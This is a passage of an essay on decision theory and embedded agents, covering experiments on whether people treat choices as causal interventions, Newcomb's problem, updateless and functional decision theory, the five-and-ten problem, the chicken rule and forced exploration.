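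Di Tillio and colleagues also prove that a reasoner who already sees everything that follows from her beliefs can't improve her predictions by adding counterfactuals to her evidence. She works out those counterfactuals from her beliefs, which already imply anything she could learn from them. People don't see everything that follows from their beliefs, so imagining a particular case may help them notice something they already knew, but it can't supply a belief about the $10 that they had no grounds for.

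## Do people treat their own choices as interventions from outside?

People's choices have causes, such as habits, tastes and worries. Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, propose that people disregard these causes when they compare their options. On this view, a person choosing builds a causal model of her situation and treats her own act as an intervention. She cuts the links from the act's causes and keeps the links to its effects, so she doesn't treat the act as evidence about what kind of person she is. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, had already described deliberate decisions as imaginary interventions on simplified causal models.

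### Common causes and direct causes

Suppose Erin is wondering whether to take a food supplement that in fact does nothing. Half of all people worry about their health. Of the worriers, 80% take the supplement, and 90% are in good health whether they take it or not. Of everyone else, 20% take it and 40% are in good health. The causal graph has three variables:

```
Before the cut:  takes supplement ← worries → good health
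After the cut:   takes supplement   worries → good health
```

Four out of five people who take the supplement are worriers, so 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of them are in good health. Among people who don't take it, the figure is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. If Erin intervenes in her model, her chance of being a worrier stays at 50%, and her chance of good health is 65% whatever she does. Let good health be worth 100 to her and the supplement cost her 5. The table also shows what happens if the supplement itself causes the whole difference between 50% and 80%:

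| Why takers are healthier | Conditioning: take it / leave it | Intervention: take it / leave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worrying causes both | 75 / 50 | 60 / 65 |
| The supplement improves health | 75 / 50 | 75 / 50 |

Someone who conditions buys the supplement in both cases. Someone who intervenes buys it only if it works.

Cutting the link from damage to the act also removes the error in the cosmic-ray example. That agent rated the right path poorly because it would take that path only if damaged. With the link cut, the chance of damage stays at one in a million whichever path the agent imagines taking, so the right path keeps almost its full value of 10.

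However, Erin presumably knows whether she worries about her health. If she does, her chance of good health is 90% with or without the supplement, so conditioning also leads her to save her money. This is Eells's defence of conditioning, and it makes the experiments harder to interpret, because people can choose correctly without treating their choice as an intervention. A good test needs a common cause whose state the chooser doesn't know.

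### Predicting what an intervention will do

Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, ran such a test, but asked for predictions instead of choices. They told 48 students about three invented substances in chimpanzees' blood. Some students read that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan. The others read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. Everyone then saw the same records of 20 animals. Ten had high sonin, and eight of those also had high xanthan.

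The students next imagined 20 new chimpanzees. A doctor had either found their sonin to be high or normal, or had raised or lowered it. The students estimated how many of the 20 would have high xanthan (correct answers in brackets):

| Sonin in the new animals | Pixin causes both | Sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found to be high | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| Raised by the doctor | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
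| Found to be normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| Lowered by the doctor | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

When pixin caused both sonin and xanthan, students expected much less xanthan after an injection of sonin than after merely finding sonin. They had seen no injected animals, so they can't have learned this by counting cases and must have used the causal model. Self-knowledge couldn't help them, because nobody had told them the new animals' pixin levels.

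The students did not treat the intervention as completely breaking the link between pixin and sonin. If pixin is the common cause of sonin and xanthan, raising or lowering sonin should make no difference to xanthan, yet the average estimates for xanthan were 9.0 when sonin was raised and 6.3 when it was lowered. Waldmann and Hagmayer think that students had trouble imagining a decrease in a level that was already normal. In a similar experiment with five substances, some participants said that lowering one substance might push the others below normal too.

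### Choosing for oneself

Hagmayer and Sloman tested this distinction in decisions with four experiments. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure of the situation rather than the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. The last two showed that people treat choices and interventions similarly. Nichols and Danks (2007), in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, describe an earlier study in which Hagmayer and Sloman tested the same contrast. People who were told that A and a desirable outcome went together because A caused the outcome wanted to bring A about. They were comparatively indifferent when a hidden common cause explained the correlation.

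Nichols and Danks tested whether people could also choose well when they had to learn the causes from examples, with money at stake. They showed 48 students a series of plants, some with one or both of two fertilisers, and paid them $1 if the fertiliser they then picked made a flower bloom. When only one fertiliser worked, 45 students picked it. When both worked but one was much stronger, 39 picked the stronger. The students were worse at describing what they had learned. On a scale from −100 (always prevents blooming) to +100 (always causes it), they gave the useless fertiliser an average of −23. But the experiment can't show that they treated their choice as an intervention. The fertilisers had been applied independently of each other and had no common cause with blooming, so conditioning leads to the same choices as intervening.

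Meder and Hagmayer (2009) ran a harder test in *Causal Induction Enables Adaptive Decision Making*. Sixty students tried to make bacteria produce a vaccine by applying substances that switched on two genes, A and B. Each active gene was worth 100 points. One substance, L, was clearly the best choice, and most students settled on it over 100 trials. For some students, L switched on A, which often switched on B. For the rest, L acted on each gene separately.

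The experimenters then offered a new substance that always turned on gene A, and gave no more feedback. In the chain, the new substance was worth 175 points on average and L was worth 131. Where L was a common cause, the new substance was worth only 100, and L was worth 130 or 152, depending on the group. Someone who considered only how often the genes had been active together would choose the new substance in every group. In the 130-point group, for example, B had been active in about 65% of the cases in which A was, so the new substance would seem to be worth 165.

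Most students didn't make this mistake. In the chain group, 70% preferred the new substance, compared with 33% of those with a common cause. Nobody had told them the causal structure, but they could see that B came on a second after A in the chain, and at the same moment as A in the other groups. Most later picked the correct diagram. In a longer series of studies, Hagmayer and Meder (*Repeated causal decision making*) found that people's causal beliefs also guide how they interpret the results of their decisions, and that they revise those beliefs in light of the results.

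Still, a third of the common-cause participants preferred the worse substance. The findings about genes and fertilisers also apply only partly to the five-and-ten problem, where the formal agent goes wrong because its act is a sign of what the agent is like. A student's choice of substance was no sign of anything about the student, because nothing in the student's character was connected with the bacteria.

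### When an act is a sign about the person

George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested such a case in 1984. Participants held an arm in painfully cold water, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. Between the two tests, the researchers told some participants that people with a healthy type of heart, who live longer, can bear the cold for longer after exercise. They told others that people with this type of heart can bear it for less time. In the second test, participants tended to change how long they endured the cold in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart.

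Leaving an arm in cold water doesn't give anyone a better heart. A person who treated her choice as an intervention from outside, cutting the link from heart to endurance, would have had no reason to suffer longer. These participants therefore seem to have held on to get good news about their hearts. Most of them denied having tried to change their result. Those who admitted it were less inclined to conclude that their hearts were healthy, and seem to have understood that endurance loses its value as a sign when it is deliberate. The others may have avoided noticing that theirs was deliberate.

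Hagmayer and Sloman discuss self-deception as an example of faulty causal inference in choice. That seems fair, but self-deception also limits their hypothesis. If people treat an act as an intervention only when they admit to themselves that they are choosing it, then whether they do so depends on being honest with themselves about their motives, and people aren't always.

The prisoner's dilemma is another game in which people may treat an act as a sign. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Tversky had students play a series of these games against unknown opponents. When players knew the opponent had defected, 3% cooperated, and when they knew the opponent had cooperated, 16% did. When they didn't know, 37% cooperated.

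In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who treats the opponent's move as fixed should defect without needing to know what it is, because defecting is better either way. Many players defected in both cases when they knew the opponent's move, yet cooperated when they didn't. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people act as if their cooperation could make the opponent cooperate, even though they don't believe it can. They called this quasi-magical thinking. Some players may not have worked through the two cases, but that wouldn't explain why their unreflective choice was to cooperate.

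### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the most famous test of these ideas in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday, a being that is very good at predicting such choices put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would one-box, and otherwise left it empty.

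Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Conditioning gives:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Treating the choice as an intervention cuts the link between the act and whatever the predictor detected. If q is the probability that the million is already there, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. Conditioning favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the two methods disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

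If people always treated their choices as interventions and understood the set-up, they would take both boxes. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews what they say they would do and adds two new experiments:

| Who answered | Would take one box |
| --- | --- |
| 652 readers of *Scientific American*, 1974 | 74% |
| 19 participants, 1979 | 89% |
| 40 participants in Shafir and Tversky's study, 1992 | 65% |
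| 99 people online, new experiment 1 | 85% |
| 92 people online, new experiment 2 | 34% |

Professional philosophers are also divided. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 31% favoured one box and 40% both.

The two new experiments used almost the same story, a game show with a predicting machine. The second version added that the machine collects its information before the show. Its comprehension questions also covered all four combinations of choice and prediction, while the first version's covered only the two in which the machine was right. The researchers suspect that these extra questions were the main reason the results differed, since Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked and still found that most people took one box. Thinking about what happens when the machine is wrong reminds people that the money is already there or isn't. The participants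 also came from different websites, and the researchers excluded more than two-thirds of the people in each experiment for not following instructions or failing attention or comprehension checks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The researchers explain one-boxing by proposing that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal link. If so, most one-boxers do treat their choice as an intervention, but they apply it to a causal graph with a false arrow from the choice to the money. This would reconcile one-boxing with Hagmayer and Sloman's hypothesis, but it would also make the hypothesis harder to test, because a theorist who can add an arrow whenever people seem to condition on their choice can explain any choice. To avoid this, experimenters would have to ask people what they believe causes what before seeing how they choose.

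Answers to another question fit the hypothesis less well. Participants imagined waking the next morning with no memory of their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A two-boxer who distinguishes what a choice causes from what it is evidence of should prefer to learn that she took one box, since that would mean she was almost certainly rich. But 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment preferred to learn that they had taken both. They made the choice that follows from treating it as an intervention, but apparently without the distinction philosophers use to justify that choice.

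### The right method with the wrong causes

A person who correctly treats a choice as an intervention will still choose badly if their causal model is poor. Giving people a better model may not help, since Zheng and colleagues found in 2020 that causal information could lead to worse choices on familiar topics, although it helped with unfamiliar ones.

*Causal information changes how we reason* (2025) repeated this finding with 337 Americans, who answered questions about body weight, retirement savings and diabetes. They got 61.6% of answers right without any causal information, 53.5% with a relevant explanation in words, and 50.1% with a causal diagram. Besides the diagram, people considered side effects, how hard each option would be, and their own preferences. One participant recommended exercise because they felt that people take too much medication. Those who relied on the diagram alone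 did better, and the researchers think people had trouble combining new information with beliefs that only partly matched it.

Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, objects that many of the wrong options in earlier studies were so silly that people could reject them without any causal knowledge. One question about keeping a healthy weight offered fast-forwarding through television commercials as an option. Müller instead asked people to judge several plausible ways of trimming a horse's hooves. Detailed diagrams made people slightly less sceptical of treatments that addressed the root of a problem, but they still preferred treatments that only fixed its symptoms.

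This evidence shows that cutting the causal links into an act is only one part of choosing well, and that having the right links in the first place may be harder. It does not show that people fail to cut the links into their acts.

### Where is the act?

An embedded agent must also decide where in its model to cut the action off from its causes. As Soares and Fallenstein objected, nothing in a detailed description of neurons or transistors marks one event as "the act". They add that ignoring the machinery can leave out something that matters. For example, a computer may be at risk of overheating, and choosing some actions may take more computation than choosing others. If its model contains only a point labelled "action", with everything before it cut away, the model leaves out the heat produced by working out the action. A chess player short of time has the same difficulty, because finding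 a brilliant move may take the minutes she needs for the rest of the game.

People seem to manage by treating an act as a single event, such as reaching for a bill, and this is good enough when nothing else important depends on how they decide. But their acts aren't literally interventions from outside. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* explains that an intervention makes an act independent of its usual causes, and that some other cause has to produce this independence. In a medical trial, for instance, participants may take a drug because the researchers pay them, so taking it is no longer a sign of concern for their health. A person who deliberates has no such outside cause acting on her, and her usual concerns still shape what she does. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour therefore suggested that defenders of conditioning and defenders of intervention disagree about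 whether a decision is an intervention, not about what is rational.

Sometimes the cut clearly helps. In Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, a trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher can predict the program perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal. The researcher demands $100 million if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't, and otherwise sends nothing. A program that conditions treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal, so it pays. Its average loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A program that intervenes treats the scandal as unaffected by paying, so it refuses, and its average loss is 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

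In the twin prisoner's dilemma, many people reject the answer reached by treating one's own choice as an intervention from outside. Two identical deterministic programs play each other once, and each knows they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that treats its own act as an intervention assigns a fixed probability p to its twin cooperating, whichever act it considers. Its expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 2p + 1 if it defects, so it defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating.

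The calculation includes a case that can't happen, in which one program defects while the other cooperates. Cooperators can also do better when the twins are imperfect. If the other player makes the same choice 90% of the time, a player who cooperates gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and one who defects gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperators do better whenever the choices match more than 75% of the time.

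### The case for the ordinary causal answer

Defenders of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by intervention, accept that one-boxers and cooperating twins usually end up richer, but deny that this makes their choices rational. By the time a person faces Newcomb's choice, the million is either in the box or it isn't, and a friend who could see inside would tell her to take both boxes either way. Lewis replied to the richer one-boxers that the predictor had decided in advance to reward irrationality.

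James Joyce, another defender, distinguishes how good an act is as news from how good it is at bringing about results. A two-boxer can wish she were the type of person who takes one box, because such people get the million. But that wish gives her no reason to leave $1,000 behind once the predictor has made its decision. Joyce thinks the conflict between the two kinds of value explains why people feel torn, and that they should choose acts for what they bring about.

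This defence is strongest for a single decision that nobody can now influence by choosing differently. It is weaker for someone who can still decide what kind of chooser to be. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal decision theorist about to be copied would want to change itself into something that cooperates with its copy. After the copying, it would see no reason to make that change. The same preferences therefore lead to different behaviour depending on when the agent decides.

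### Intervening on a policy or a decision rule

One response is to choose a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and a trading program $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a program that treats each act as a separate intervention pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A program that compares whole policies chooses "never pay", because under that policy the researcher doesn't release the virus at all.

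In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009), the agent picks the best policy without first updating on what it has observed. It supposes a change in the output of its decision rule rather than in one physical act, so everything else that follows the same rule changes too. Twins both cooperate, because each considers only two possibilities, that both cooperate or that both defect. An agent using Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory likewise chooses the best output for its decision rule, and it takes one box because the predictor's forecast depends on that rule.

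Soares and Fallenstein suggest that people already reason in this way. They write that a person asked whether an agent should give in to the virus might answer that it should refuse, because the answer determines whether anyone blackmails it. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment, and the person in their example is advising an agent from outside and has no virus on her own machine.

Everyday policies don't settle the question. A parent who never buys sweets for a screaming child seems to be following a policy, but refusing also teaches the child not to scream next time, so a parent using ordinary causal reasoning would refuse too. The choices of Shafir and Tversky's players are slightly better evidence, and they suggest that people don't choose as updateless agents would. An updateless agent facing its twin would cooperate even after learning that the twin had cooperated. Most players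 who learned that their opponent had cooperated defected, though their opponents were strangers, not twins.

Moving the cut from the act to the decision rule also brings back the original problem. A person can imagine her hand taking the $10 even though her decision rule selects the $5, because hands can slip. To imagine the rule selecting the $10, she has to suppose that a fixed procedure returns something it doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to draw graphs that show logical connections as well as causal ones, but it was unclear how to draw them or how a change should spread through them. Someone choosing alone between two bills doesn't need such a graph, because neither bill's value depends on her decision rule.

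## Does it help not to know in advance what one will choose?

The formal agent's trouble starts when it works out which bill it will take. If it didn't know, it couldn't use that knowledge to misjudge the other bill. Some philosophers think people never know what they will choose while they are still deliberating. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that a person deciding between two acts should not assign a probability to performing either.

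Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this thesis. On the weak version, a person who is choosing never gives any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, which Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defend, she gives them no probabilities at all. Other people may still forecast her choice, and on Levi's view she may forecast the choices she will make next week.

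Either version would avoid dividing zero by zero, but the weak one doesn't guarantee sensible estimates. The agent in the cosmic-ray example satisfies the weak version because it gives the right path a probability of one in a million, yet it still values that path at −100. The strong version leaves no probability to divide by, so a person needs another source for "if I take the $10, I have $10". Levi allows her to have conditional probabilities like this one directly.

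### Betting on one's own choice

The main arguments for the strong version treat probabilities as betting rates. If a person thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, her probability of rain is 70%.

Spohn argued in 1977 that nobody has a betting rate for an act she is choosing. Suppose Fay is choosing between $5 and $10, and someone offers her a bet that costs $12 and pays $18 if she takes the $5. With the bet and the $5 she would end up with $11, so she should accept. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, she would end up with only $7, so she should refuse. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, so her answers depend on the net gain and not on a betting rate.

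Levi's argument uses a bet on the better option:

1. Someone offers Fay a bet that pays $100 if she takes the $10. Even at a price of $99, she would end up with $11 by betting and taking the $10, so she should accept any price up to $100.
2. Her betting rate is therefore 100%. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will take the $10.
3. An act that she is certain she won't perform is not open to her, so she can't choose the $5.
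4. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so only the best options are ever open, and rules for choosing never rule anything out.
5. Rules for choosing should sometimes rule something out. Fay should therefore have no probabilities for her options.

Levi doesn't claim that such probabilities are contradictory. He says that Fay could have them, but that they would be useless for deliberating.

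Rabinowicz objects to the first step. Fay is willing to make the bet and take the $10 as a package, but she may not want to pay $99 for the bet alone if she has any doubt that she will take the $10. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might stay in his lane. Levi replies that Fay controls both parts, so the example leaves no room for such doubt. Spohn's argument has a related weakness, because it seems to assume that Fay confidently predicts her own choice to take the $5 after betting on it.

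Rabinowicz accepts that people have no ordinary betting rates for acts under deliberation, but concludes that probabilities aren't always betting rates. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives a good example of why. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone offered him a million dollars for doing so, he would probably lie awake, so the bet would change the probability it is meant to measure.

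Hájek also rejects the later steps. Fay needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, and even if she is, she may need to deliberate to find out which choice is rational. Being certain that she won't take the $5 doesn't make her unable to take it. If two options are equally good, she can choose by tossing a fair coin, in which case she should give each option a probability of 1/2.

### Do these probabilities have a use?

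Spohn also argued, more simply, that a person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so the act's probability plays no part in her choice. The philosopher Huw Price adds that, from her own point of view, she has no evidence about what she will choose. According to Hájek, James Joyce holds almost the opposite view, that her own will gives her stronger evidence than any onlooker has. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that such disagreements are often about words, since Joyce and his opponents use "intention", "prediction" and "belief" differently.

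Rabinowicz thinks the probabilities people assign to their own choices can be useful. A person can save time by not thinking hard about an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. These probabilities also help to explain why some people waver. In a well-known example, a man believes that Death has predicted whether he will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. The more he leans towards one city, the better the other looks. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as this kind of process. The agent starts with probabilities for its options, raises the probability of those that look better than its present mixture, recalculates, and repeats until it settles.

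The strong version also excludes more probabilities than one might expect. If Anna accepts her neighbour's figures, rain has a probability of 80% if she takes her umbrella, 10% if she leaves it and 30% overall. These figures determine the probability that she takes it:

P(takes umbrella) = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 2/7

Anna would therefore have to give up at least one of the three figures, perhaps her probability of rain, while she deliberates about the umbrella. Levi accepts such consequences. He denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem, because the figures theorists use to solve it imply probabilities for the chooser's own options.

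Rabinowicz asks why anyone should give up a probability that was based on good evidence and does no harm. Such a probability causes harm in the five-and-ten problem, but only because the agent uses it to work out what an option is worth. Vavova describes the thesis as a claim about what it is rational to take into account while deliberating. On that reading, a person could have the prediction as long as she didn't use it in her deliberation.

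Even that seems too strict. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that the case against using such predictions doesn't justify banning them. Someone who knows that she will finish any box of chocolates she opens has a good reason not to open one. She is using a prediction about herself to work out what would happen if she opened the box. This is different from inferring that the chocolates must be bad because she isn't going to buy them.

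### What "could" means in a deterministic search

Levi's third step treats an act that Fay certainly won't perform as closed to her. On Yudkowsky and Drescher's account of choice, it can still be open. Some chess programs always make the same move in the same position. Such a program lists the legal moves, works out where each one leads, and plays the one with the highest score. During the search, "the program could move its queen" means that the search can reach this move and hasn't yet evaluated it. That is true even if the program is certain to move a pawn, because "could" describes a stage of the search and doesn't require the laws of physics to leave the move undetermined.

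Drescher's agent could walk off the cliff in this sense, although it never will. Determinism doesn't rule this out, and the search even depends on something like it, because the scores have to determine the move. But if the program already knew before finishing the search that it would move a pawn, and deleted the queen move for that reason or used that knowledge to score it, its choice would no longer depend properly on the position. On this account, the program therefore has to ignore its eventual choice only until it has evaluated the options.

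The forum post *Decisions are not about changing the world* goes further and describes deciding as learning which possible world one lives in. The chooser lists the possible worlds and compares what she gets in each. In one of its examples, an agent can try to take $1 or $100. With a small probability p, a cosmic ray makes her take the other amount, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up:

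- trying to take $100: (1 − p) × 100 + p × (1 − 1,000)
- trying to take $1: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (100 − 1,000)

The first is larger whenever p is below 50%. The calculation works because the ray is equally likely whichever amount she tries to take. It also requires her to list the worlds before she knows her choice. If she already knew that she would try to take the $1 and ruled out every world in which she didn't, she would have nothing to compare that choice with.

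It also helps an agent not to be certain which decision rule it follows. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, objects that if their agent supposes that its rule gives an output it doesn't give, anything follows in ordinary mathematics, even that one of Newcomb's boxes contains a round square. The paper suggests that the agent instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." This is at least possible, since some agents do choose A, but the agent can't consistently suppose this while holding fixed that it follows a rule that never chooses A.

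### How the chicken rule blocks the spurious proof

Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it won't take an option must take that option. Theorists call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. An agent that follows the rule looks like this:

```
A:  Look for proofs, up to a limit L, that A() ≠ 5 or that A() ≠ 10
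    If there is one, take the option that the first such proof rules out
    Otherwise, look for shorter proofs of what each option pays
    Take the option with the higher proven payment
```

The universe program is the same as before. We can now show that A never finds a proof that taking the $10 pays nothing:

1. By reading U, the proof system can prove "if A takes 10, U pays 10".
2. Suppose that it can also prove "if A takes 10, U pays 0".
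3. U can't pay both 10 and 0, so the two proofs combine into a proof that A doesn't take 10.
4. A finds this proof in its first search and takes 10.
5. The system has therefore proved something false.

If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the supposition in step 2 must be wrong. (If A had found a proof that it doesn't take 5 first, it would have taken 5, and that proof would have been the false one.)

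The first search also has to cover long enough proofs. Suppose A considers payment proofs of up to 1,000 lines, the genuine proof about the $10 has 20 lines, and combining two proofs takes another five. L then has to be at least 1,025 lines. Otherwise, A could find a spurious proof without having found the prediction of its own choice that the proof implies.

The rule breaks the original argument at the step that used Löb's theorem. Let P again be the statement that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays nothing. Without the rule, the system could show that if P is provable, then P is true. With the rule, a short enough proof of P would lead A to take the $10 and receive $10, so P would be false.

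If the proof system is sound, A never has to act on the rule. It goes on to the second search, finds the genuine proofs and takes the $10. But A can't prove within the limit L that it will take the $10, because such a proof would easily give a proof that it doesn't take the $5, and the rule would then make it take the $5. The rule therefore keeps A from knowing its own choice in advance, though an outsider who assumes that the system is sound can see at once that A takes the $10.

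Demski and Garrabrant mention a similar rule for agents that use probabilities: "if the agent is too sure about its action, it takes a different one." They propose it to keep an agent from predicting its own occasional random exploration.

### Predictions that get round the rule, and other problems

An agent may be able to learn about its choice from a fact that doesn't mention the choice. Suppose that A always pictures the number on a bill just before taking it, and never pictures any other number. From a brain scan, someone might prove that A pictures only 5 without proving that it takes the $5. If we suppose that A takes the $10, it must picture 10. This contradicts the proof that it pictures only 5, so any payment seems to follow from taking the $10.

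These facts don't seem enough to show that the rule fails. They also imply that A doesn't take the $10, which takes only one more step to prove. If L is high enough, A finds the proof and takes the $10, so the supposed facts can't all be true. The problem is harder if the picture is only a very reliable sign of the choice. A then has no proof that would trigger the rule, but it may still expect that it would take the $10 only if it had malfunctioned, as in the original cosmic-ray example.

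The rule also requires an enormous amount of computation, because A has to check every possible proof up to the limit before it can look at the payments. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^26 strings of length 20. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 3.3 billion years, and useful proofs are usually much longer. The rule fixes the agent's problem with self-knowledge but makes its problem with exhaustive enumeration worse. In Slepnev's universe with the long added computation, the genuine proof is longer, so the limit has to be even higher.

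Someone who can tamper with the proof system can also use the rule against the agent. Suppose A has a third option, drinking a glass of petrol. If an enemy adds the false axiom "A doesn't drink the petrol", A has to drink it. The probabilistic version doesn't need an enemy, because an agent that becomes too sure it won't drink the petrol has to do something else, and it may pick the petrol.

Applying the rule to spoken forecasts would be worse, since a thief could say, "You won't give me your wallet." But believing every forecast and acting accordingly is dangerous too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a powerful predictor can control an agent that does what it is told it will do, by choosing which true prediction to share. If the agent always does the opposite, a predictor that shares its predictions can't be accurate. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes more generally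 that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation.

### What people know about their own choices

People often know what they will choose, and this seldom seems to affect how they value the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant's person knows that she will take the $10, and still knows that the $5 bill is worth $5. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes Jack, who can take the bus into town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack certainly won't hire the limousine, and would do so only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. Hájek points out that people can also compare the probabilities of their options while they are still deliberating. A diner who hasn't yet chosen her wine can be sure that she is more likely to have red wine than to drink a shot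 of petrol.

People sometimes mispredict their own choices. In a study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil in a charity sale, but only 43% did. They expected 56% of their fellow students to buy one, which was more realistic. These errors don't support the idea that ignorance protects people, because the students did have expectations about their own choices, and a confident but false prediction could distort the value of an option as badly as a true one.

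Making a prediction can also change what people do. Steven Sherman (1980) had callers ask people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48% predicted that they would. When callers later asked people to do it, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. The predictions were partly self-fulfilling, as the formal agent's are. But people may have agreed because they wanted to be consistent, and the result doesn't show that they thought collecting was more worthwhile than before.

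How a person knows what she will choose probably matters more than whether she knows it in advance. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk from what they tell you, without having decided to go. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but that view is based on your reasons for acting. Fay usually knows in this second way that she will take the $10, because her knowledge depends on her having compared the bills. The formal agent reasons in the opposite direction, from its choice to the value of the $10.

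Not knowing what they will choose can therefore explain how some formal agents avoid the spurious proof, but it explains little about how people do. At most, people may need to set aside what they expect to choose while they evaluate their options. If a reliable machine forecast that Fay would take the $5, she would probably take the $10 anyway. If it forecast that she wouldn't drink petrol, she still wouldn't drink it. An agent that applied the chicken rule to these forecasts would defy both, so it would drink the petrol as well as take the $10.

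## Does trying options correct false beliefs about them?

People correct many false beliefs about their options by trying them. For example, someone who doubts that a $10 bill is worth $10 can try to spend it. But this only works for options people try, and they usually don't try an option they think is bad.

Suppose Gwen sells cakes and chooses each morning between two pitches. The covered market always earns her £5. The riverside earns £20 on 60% of days and loses £10 on the other 40%, so it averages 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = £8. Gwen doesn't know these odds. If she tries the riverside once and never returns after a loss, she has a 40% chance of abandoning the better pitch. If that happens, she earns £3 a day less on average than she could for as long as she trades.

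Keeping careful records can make this worse. Suppose she starts at the riverside and leaves only when its average falls below £5, which happens as soon as losing days outnumber winning days. Let a be the chance that this ever happens. She loses on the first day with probability 0.4. If she wins instead, the losing days have to catch up and then overtake, and each of those steps has probability a. So:

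a = 0.4 + 0.6 × a²

This gives a = 2/3. The other solution, a = 1, doesn't apply, because winning days are more common and sometimes build up a lead that they never lose. Gwen now risks being disappointed by the riverside every day, rather than only on the one day she judged it by before. Once she leaves, her records for it never change again.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that a spurious counterfactual can also last because the agent avoids the option, but Gwen's belief has a different source. She thinks badly of the riverside because she lost money there, and she would think so even if she had no idea where she would go tomorrow. The agent in the five-and-ten problem gets its low estimate of the $10 from reasoning about its own choice, not from bad experience. Gwen lacks data, so another trader could correct her belief by showing her a year of riverside takings. The proof-searching agent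 still undervalues the $10 even though it can already prove that taking it pays $10.

### Forced exploration

One remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent occasionally take every option, whatever it believes. If Gwen goes to the pitch she thinks is worse on a random 2% of days, she retries the rejected riverside once every 50 days on average, although she has a 36% chance of not going at all in a given 50 days. In the long run, her average for the riverside approaches £8 and she moves back. After that, exploring costs her £3 on 2% of days, or an average of 6p a day, whereas staying away from the riverside would have cost her £3 a day.

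Retrying rejected options in about 2% of choices would be too low a rate to correct false beliefs when decisions are rare. An employee who chooses a health plan once a year would retry a rejected plan about once in 50 years.

Forced exploration also corrects the agent's estimate in the cosmic-ray example. If the agent goes right at random 2% of the time while working normally, its estimate for the right path rises from −100 to about 9.99, close to the true value of 10.

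This works only if the agent can't foresee when it will explore. Suppose it rolls a 50-sided die, explores if the die shows 1, and looks at the die before thinking about the paths. On any other roll, it knows that it would go right only if damaged, so its estimate for that round is −100 again. If it treats its past explorations as a separate kind of case, it can know that going right after rolling a 1 has always yielded 10 and still expect −100 from going right after rolling a 2. Demski and Garrabrant's probabilistic version of the chicken rule guards against this foresight.

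Trying options at random can also be dangerous. Suppose an agent has rejected four options, one of which is drinking petrol. If it has a 2% chance each day of trying one of the four at random, it has a 63% chance of drinking the petrol within 200 days.

### Acting at random and acting on a policy

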